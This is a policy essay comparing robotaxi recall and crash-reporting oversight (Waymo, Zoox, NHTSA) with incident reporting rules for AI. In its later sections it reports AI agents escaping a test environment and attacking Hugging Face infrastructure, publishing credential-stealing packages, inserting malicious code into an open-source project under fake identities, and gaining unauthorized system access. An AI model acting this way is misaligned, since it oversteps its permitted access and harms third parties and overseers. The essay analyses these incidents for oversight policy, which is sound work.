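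Critics also object that many recalls merely record a repair already made. In at least four of the five Zoox cases, the company had updated its vehicles by the time it filed or announced the recall. Waymo likewise recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 over software it had replaced the previous November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). A late filing is still useful because it commits the company to a description of the fault and a date for the repair, which lets anyone check whether the fault comes back.

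In December 2025 Waymo reported in a recall that its vehicles would sometimes stop for a school bus and then drive on while the lights were still flashing, and that every affected vehicle already had the software remedy (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles to find out whether the remedy had failed. Most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

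### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

On April 11 and 19, 2026, six Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to handle closures better. On May 18, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on a recall on June 8 and began updating the software on June 16. It began returning to freeways on June 25, and by June 29 all 3,871 vehicles had the fix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

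Waymo's remedy was new software that was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slowed the vehicle when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a vehicle that had entered a zone.

The earlier update did not solve the problem. Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo recorded eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes. It released another update on November 6 to reduce how often its vehicles encountered such lanes, but three days later three vehicles entered lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to the federal filing quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these 11 events.

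California's motor vehicle department then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety." Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and on November 19 filed a new recall of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had no final remedy at the end of November and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

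Waymo therefore tried three remedies in 2026, and more incidents followed each one. The June recall covered only its fifth-generation driving system, while the November recall also covers the sixth, so some of the later incidents may have involved vehicles outside the first recall. The June software may also have made such errors rarer, but nobody outside the company can tell without knowing how many miles its cars drove on freeways. Still, a completed recall does not mean that the fault is gone. A mechanic who replaces a faulty brake part can confirm that the new one is sound, whereas a software fix can only be proven by how the vehicles behave afterward, on roads that keep changing.

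Keeping the vehicles off freeways stopped the incidents, and a recall alone doesn't keep them off. California could impose a ban because it controls Waymo's permits, and NHTSA has a similar power over Zoox through the exemption.

### The Standing General Order

Recalls depend on somebody noticing a pattern. For crashes, NHTSA's main source of information is the Standing General Order, which it first issued in 2021. The order requires the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names and serves with it to report certain crashes on public roads if an automated driving system was engaged at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. The order also covers driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises, but only for more serious crashes.

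Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five calendar days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to a hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needs towing. Companies must report less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if their vehicle was the only one involved or hit something. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 a day. Most of the reported information becomes public.

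This version took effect in June 2025 and is less demanding than the earlier order, which had a one-day deadline for reports, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*. NHTSA also added the $1,000 threshold, shortened the form, and stopped requiring duplicate reports and monthly reports from companies with no crashes. The law firm Sidley noted that some people had expected the new administration to repeal the order (*NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*). Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, welcomed the decision to keep the order but complained that the new version dropped some useful reports and did little about companies that underreport (*Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*).

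The order runs until April 2028. In May 2026, after receiving 14 comments, NHTSA decided to keep it in its current form and asked the White House budget office to approve the paperwork for another three years. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026).

Zoox's demonstration exemption required much more reporting than the industry-wide order. The table compares that order with the reporting conditions in NHTSA's August 2025 letter.

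| Event or figure | Standing General Order | Zoox's demonstration exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crash | Five calendar days | One business day |
| Minor crash | Monthly, above the threshold | One business day |
| Risky event with no crash or injury | No report | Five business days |
| System failures, unplanned remote help, very hard braking | No report | Monthly |
| Miles driven | No report | Monthly, for each vehicle |

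The letter defined a risky event as any situation in which a vehicle endangered someone inside or outside it. The examples included traffic citations, unexpected lane departures and stops of more than two minutes in a travel lane when the vehicle needed outside help. Zoox therefore had to report lane departures when the crossings began in August 2025, even though none of them led to a crash. Zoox also had to keep video of the events in its monthly reports for at least four months.

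### The fire scene

On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, where emergency crews had not yet put out cones. The vehicle drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote assistant guided it back out, and the crews then closed two of the three lanes with cones.

Zoox reported the event to NHTSA on June 25, as the exemption required. It found no similar event in its records, discussed the cause with the agency and decided on July 7 to file a recall. The updated software went out on July 15, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Campbell (2026) noted in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* that NHTSA had recently called on the industry to handle emergencies better.

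The Standing General Order alone would not have required a report. It defines a crash as a physical impact that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A vehicle can also count as involved if its driving contributed to somebody else's impact. Zoox described no impact of either kind, and nobody was hurt. Without the exemption, Zoox would still have had to file a recall once it decided the software was defective, but it could have investigated for weeks before telling NHTSA.

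The reporting system worked well here. One harmless event led to a fix for the whole fleet in 25 days, and there was no second event. But the duty to report it came from the exemption, which Waymo doesn't need because its cars have pedals. Waymo therefore had no such duty for the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November, and the order didn't require reports of them either, since none involved a collision. Having pedals has little to do with whether a car's software recognizes a fire scene or a row of cones.

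### How much companies should report

In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA considered requiring companies to report near misses but declined because of the burden on them. It estimates that the current order takes the industry 19,208 hours a year. In its experience, reports of minor "fender benders" are also less likely to lead to further action, and collecting fewer of them gives staff more time for serious crashes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, was among the commenters concerned about the order's requirements.

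The worry about volume is reasonable. Zoox's monthly reports had to include every unplanned instance of remote guidance, and the same rule for more than 4,000 Waymo vehicles could overwhelm NHTSA with routine events. But the volume of reports is a weaker reason to exclude every event without an impact, because NHTSA could require reports of just a few kinds of events that are dangerous and easy to define, such as entering a closed lane or an emergency scene, or passing a stopped school bus.

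The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, complains that most companies do not report how many miles their automated vehicles drive, so nobody can work out a crash rate from the federal data. If two companies each report 20 crashes, but one drove a million miles and the other drove ten million, the first crashed ten times as often per mile. The institute also objects that there is no clear common standard for what to report. Robotaxi companies report scrapes that a human driver would probably never mention, so a simple comparison with human drivers is unfair to the robotaxis.

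The order sets a damage threshold, so the second objection applies mainly to comparisons with human drivers. The 2025 change also makes it harder to compare a company's recent crash counts with its older ones. NHTSA warns that its charts may count some crashes twice.

NHTSA says it designed the order to give early warning, not to compare crash rates. The order has worked as an early warning. Zoox reported both of its motorcycle crashes under it, and the investigation followed within two weeks. But the public and state regulators need rates to judge whether a growing fleet is getting safer. Even the 62 lane crossings, about four a week, could be alarming or trivial depending on how far the vehicles drove.

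Reporting mileage would take robotaxi operators little effort, because they can all read the figure from their own systems. Zoox had to send NHTSA a monthly total for each vehicle under the demonstration exemption. The planned regulation would be an obvious place to require the same of every operator.

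## Which lessons carry over to other autonomous AI systems

Robotaxis were among the first AI systems to act in public without a person at the controls, so writers on AI policy often look to them for lessons. Some see robotaxi oversight as a model for other AI, some see it as a warning, and some think general-purpose AI is too different for the comparison to help much. They mostly argue from self-driving cars in general, and applying their arguments to Zoox changes some of the conclusions.

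### A model, a warning or a bad comparison

Robotaxi regulation may be a useful model for other AI systems partly because it applies to fleets. Law professors Smith and Wansley (2026) point out in *Regulating Robotaxis* that companies have so far deployed automated vehicles only in fleets. A fleet owner can follow complex rules more easily than an individual car owner, and rules for a few companies may meet less political resistance than rules for tens of millions of motorists. Smith and Wansley add that the opportunity is brief, because new requirements become harder to impose once a technology is widespread and popular.

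Their article is about transport, but its point about fleets also applies to AI models that a company hosts on its own servers. Every customer uses the company's copy, and the company can change or withdraw it for everyone at once, much as Zoox can update all its robotaxis. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, makes a related proposal to regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, rather than particular models or uses.

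Missy Cummings, an automation expert and former NHTSA senior safety adviser, used self-driving cars to warn about AI more broadly in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023). She cited robotaxis from Cruise, which has since closed its service, that drove through active firefighting scenes. A Cruise car also hit the back of an articulated bus because its software had guessed the bus's length from ordinary buses and rejected the correct laser reading. She concluded that AI companies should not police themselves, and that regulators should set operating boundaries for AI systems and issue permits based on them. NHTSA later did roughly this when it limited Zoox to mapped roads and certain weather, so people who see self-driving cars as a model for governing AI and those who see them as a warning want some of the same things.

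Cummings also wrote that a language model may give you nonsense, while a self-driving car can kill you. That contrast is weaker now that language models work as agents that carry out tasks on real computer systems.

The worst example of self-policing comes from Smith (2026), in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, a letter to US senators. In 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise showed regulators a video of the first collision and did not mention the dragging. It later paid a criminal fine. Smith argues that the best proxy for a driving system's safety is whether its company is trustworthy, because establishing safety directly takes millions of miles of driving. This applies at least as well to AI models, but outsiders need to check whether the company is trustworthy, since Cruise's video would have looked like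 cooperation to anyone who didn't know about the dragging.

In 2017, Congress had two bills that would have created a federal framework for self-driving cars, and passed neither. R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* warns that keeping the status quo can be as risky as adopting the new technology, or riskier. That argument is strong for cars because about 100 people die on US roads every day, but for most AI agents, nobody has a comparable figure for the harm that delay would cause.

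Hadfield (2026) makes the best case against the whole comparison in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. Regulators could treat earlier AI as a product because developers built it for one use, such as driving or reading scans. A general-purpose model has almost limitless uses, and nobody can reliably predict what it will be able to do. Researchers can also buy a car, take it apart and crash it, but they can't afford to rebuild one of the most advanced AI models, and developers keep their methods secret.

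Zoox fits the second half of this contrast badly. NHTSA could not buy a Zoox vehicle to take apart, and the driving software is as closed to outsiders as a chatbot company's model. In that respect, Zoox is closer to an AI company than to an ordinary carmaker. The difference in purpose still holds, because everyone knows what a robotaxi is supposed to do.

### Companies that judge themselves

The European Union requires official approval before a new car model goes on sale, but for most high-risk AI it chose something closer to American self-certification. Under the EU AI Act, providers of AI for areas such as hiring and education generally check their own systems and then declare that they comply. The Act's requirements are also less specific than American car safety standards. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, note that such laws may demand a fairness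 assessment without specifying its methods or benchmarks. NHTSA could cite a rule requiring a foot-operated brake, but a regulator who doubts an AI company's declaration may have no equally specific rule to cite.

For the most powerful models, companies also write the standard. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of these models to publish detailed safety frameworks (Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, 2025, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*). A July 2025 draft would also have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law does not require them.

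Some outside checking has come from private agreements. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, for an independent investigation. METR got wide access to transcripts, and Anthropic employees could share confidential information with it. The first agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed.

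METR could probably see more of Anthropic's work than NHTSA saw of Zoox's during its audit. But METR was there at the company's invitation and could not order anyone to withdraw a model. NHTSA can stop Zoox's fleet, but it has no standard for judging the software. An AI regulator would need access like METR's and the authority to order a model withdrawn.

### Permission with conditions

NHTSA could impose conditions on Zoox because the company needed an exemption. In the US, an AI developer usually needs no federal permission to release an agent, so regulators have no approval to attach conditions to.

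Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, as introduced in September 2025, would create something like an exemption program for AI. Companies could apply for two-year waivers of federal regulations that impede them, but would have to explain how they would manage the risks. The bill would repeat a weakness of the Zoox arrangement, in which companies whose products conflict with old rules get the closest supervision. A company selling a medical chatbot might need a waiver and have to accept conditions, while one selling a programming agent with serious hacking skills might not need one.

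Hadfield proposes registration instead. Developers of the most advanced models would tell the government, in confidence, how they had trained and tested each model and what they knew of its risks, but they would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could cut it off from the market by suspending its registration. She proposes similar registration for AI agents.

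This would give a government much of the power NHTSA has over Zoox's fleet, but the power wouldn't depend on a physical feature such as a missing brake pedal. The EU already has a version of it, since the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Using it would be harder than taking 105 robotaxis off the road, because thousands of businesses may rely on one model, and a regulator who knows that will hesitate to act.

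### What AI companies must report

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's governor signed SB 53 that September. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and counts developers with annual revenue above $500 million as large developers, according to McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). MultiState (2025) described New York's RAISE Act as similar to SB 53 while the bill was awaiting signature. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

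The EU AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, in Article 73, and for the most powerful general-purpose models, in Article 55.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | 72 hours |
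| EU Article 73 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental rights | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest cases |
| EU Article 55 | The same list, which the Commission reads as including serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" |

The Article 73 deadlines come from *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practical guide for companies. The European Commission said Article 73 would apply from August 2026, but later proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems.

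The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system, and NHTSA describes its crash-reporting order the same way. Under both, most reports are required only after harm or damage has occurred, which is late for a system meant to give early warning. California's threshold is even higher, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and an accompanying set of recommendations. A catastrophic-risk report there requires 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If a foreign state stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt.

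In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents were involved, and 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office. But it did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded a registry of software packages with hundreds of their own, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI thinks the EU's unclear definition may be part of the reason.

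### A harmless attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem that month while testing how well models could hack. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says it runs these tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out what a model could do if misused. From July 25 to 28, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that they tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to help. The developer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

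Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Mythos 5 and notes that it was intentionally run without its cyber safeguards. When AISI disclosed the incident, AISI was not yet sure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test. In October, AISI published a follow-up study of why the model pursued the attack, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

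If an agent had done the same thing while working for a paying customer, and the developer had again refused the code, SB 53 would probably not have required a report. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law covers deception only when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Here the agent was trying to deceive a stranger. New York's law probably would not have required a report either. Article 73 would not apply to an ordinary programming agent, and none of the harms it lists occurred.

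Article 55 comes closest. The Commission's guidelines extend it to serious cybersecurity breaches, and LawAI argues that these include attacks by a model as well as on one. But this attack failed, and the guidelines don't make clear whether a near miss counts. The Act also may not apply to models not on the EU market, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only.

Zoox had to report to NHTSA within five business days when an empty robotaxi drove into a smoky fire scene, even though nobody was hurt. An AI company might not have to tell anyone that its agent tried to sabotage a stranger's software.

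California may close this gap. A state executive order, N-9-26, asks officials to recommend changes to SB 53, including a new definition of a reportable incident. LawAI proposes that developers report any theft of weights, autonomous cyberattack or escape by a model from its controls, even if it does no harm. A company can recognize these events without first estimating the risk of a catastrophe, just as a robotaxi company can tell that its car has entered a closed lane. LawAI also wants the state to be able to compel records and testimony. SB 53 requires only a short description of the incident and does not authorize the state's emergency office to demand a follow-up, whereas NHTSA could require Zoox to answer 20 questions under oath.

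Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the current law's limited scope. Requiring companies to report a short list of observable events would keep most of the advantage of that narrow scope. LawAI proposes that companies also report near misses in general, but these would be harder to define and could lead to the many minor reports that NHTSA worries about. Even Reason accepts that the fixed computing threshold may stop matching what models can do. LawAI would apply the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's models, partly because public data do not show whether the internal OpenAI model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack was above the threshold.

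### Who finds the faults

Reporting duties also assume that companies notice their own failures. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to measure how often this happens. They began with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026 after removing scams, deliberate misuse and other cases that didn't fit. They then searched the reports for keywords suggesting that someone had carried out any of nine duties drawn from the EU AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary US framework.

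In 77.1% of the 480 incidents, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after a system goes into use. Where the duty to report serious incidents applied, 82.9% showed no sign of a report. Companies' own monitoring caught only 24 of the incidents, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the rest. Companies at least partly met the monitoring duty in 87.5% of those 24 incidents, compared with 5.3% of the others.

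The last comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers used how an incident came to light as part of their evidence of monitoring, so incidents that companies caught themselves were bound to score well. The 77.1% figure also doesn't measure how often companies broke the law, since many of the incidents happened before the EU duties existed, and a company can monitor a system without any news report mentioning it. The database also misses most faults that companies find and fix quietly, which exaggerates the share that outsiders discover.

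Zoox found its 62 lane crossings by searching its own data, and the public learned of them because a recall filing has to explain the defect. An AI company that found 62 similar errors in its logs could usually fix them without publishing anything. The study found that the system was recalled, suspended or removed in 57.5% of the incidents, but mostly after the harm and under outside pressure.

### Where the comparison breaks down

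Zoox's exemption works partly because a robotaxi is easy to confine to certain roads and weather. An agent with internet access can reach almost anything, so the nearest equivalent is to limit the sites, accounts and tools it may use. After its July test, AISI began building finer network controls and real-time monitoring into future tests. Such limits are practical for an agent that does one job, but they make a general-purpose agent much less useful.

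An agent's errors are also harder to see than a robotaxi's. Anyone on the street can notice a robotaxi stopped in an oncoming lane, but AISI discovered its incident only after its security team detected unusual data transfers. AISI then scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behavior. A company that hosts a model can do the same if it keeps the logs.

Turning incidents into a rate is even harder. AISI's figures work out to roughly one unsanctioned action for every six attempts, but they come from two hacking exercises with safeguards off, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. Providers could count tasks instead of miles, but one task may be translating a sentence and another a day of unsupervised programming. Separate rates for similar tasks, done with similar permissions, would be more informative than one overall rate.

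Repairs are also harder to check in a general-purpose model than in a robotaxi. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that further training changes a model's weights and so makes earlier safety checks obsolete. Zoox can retest new software against the streets and conditions in which it operates, but the provider of a general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses, so a change that fixes one fault may cause another in a use that nobody thought to test.

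Still, the provider of a hosted model can keep logs, issue a fix or switch the model off. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a copy can run or alter it, and the developer can't update or delete those copies, or even write to the people who have them, as an ordinary carmaker can write to owners. Hadfield's registry might stop law-abiding businesses from using a dangerous model, but not somebody running it in private. Most of the checking for published weights therefore has to happen before release. The Zoox case offers the least guidance on that stage, because NHTSA had no driving standard to apply beforehand.
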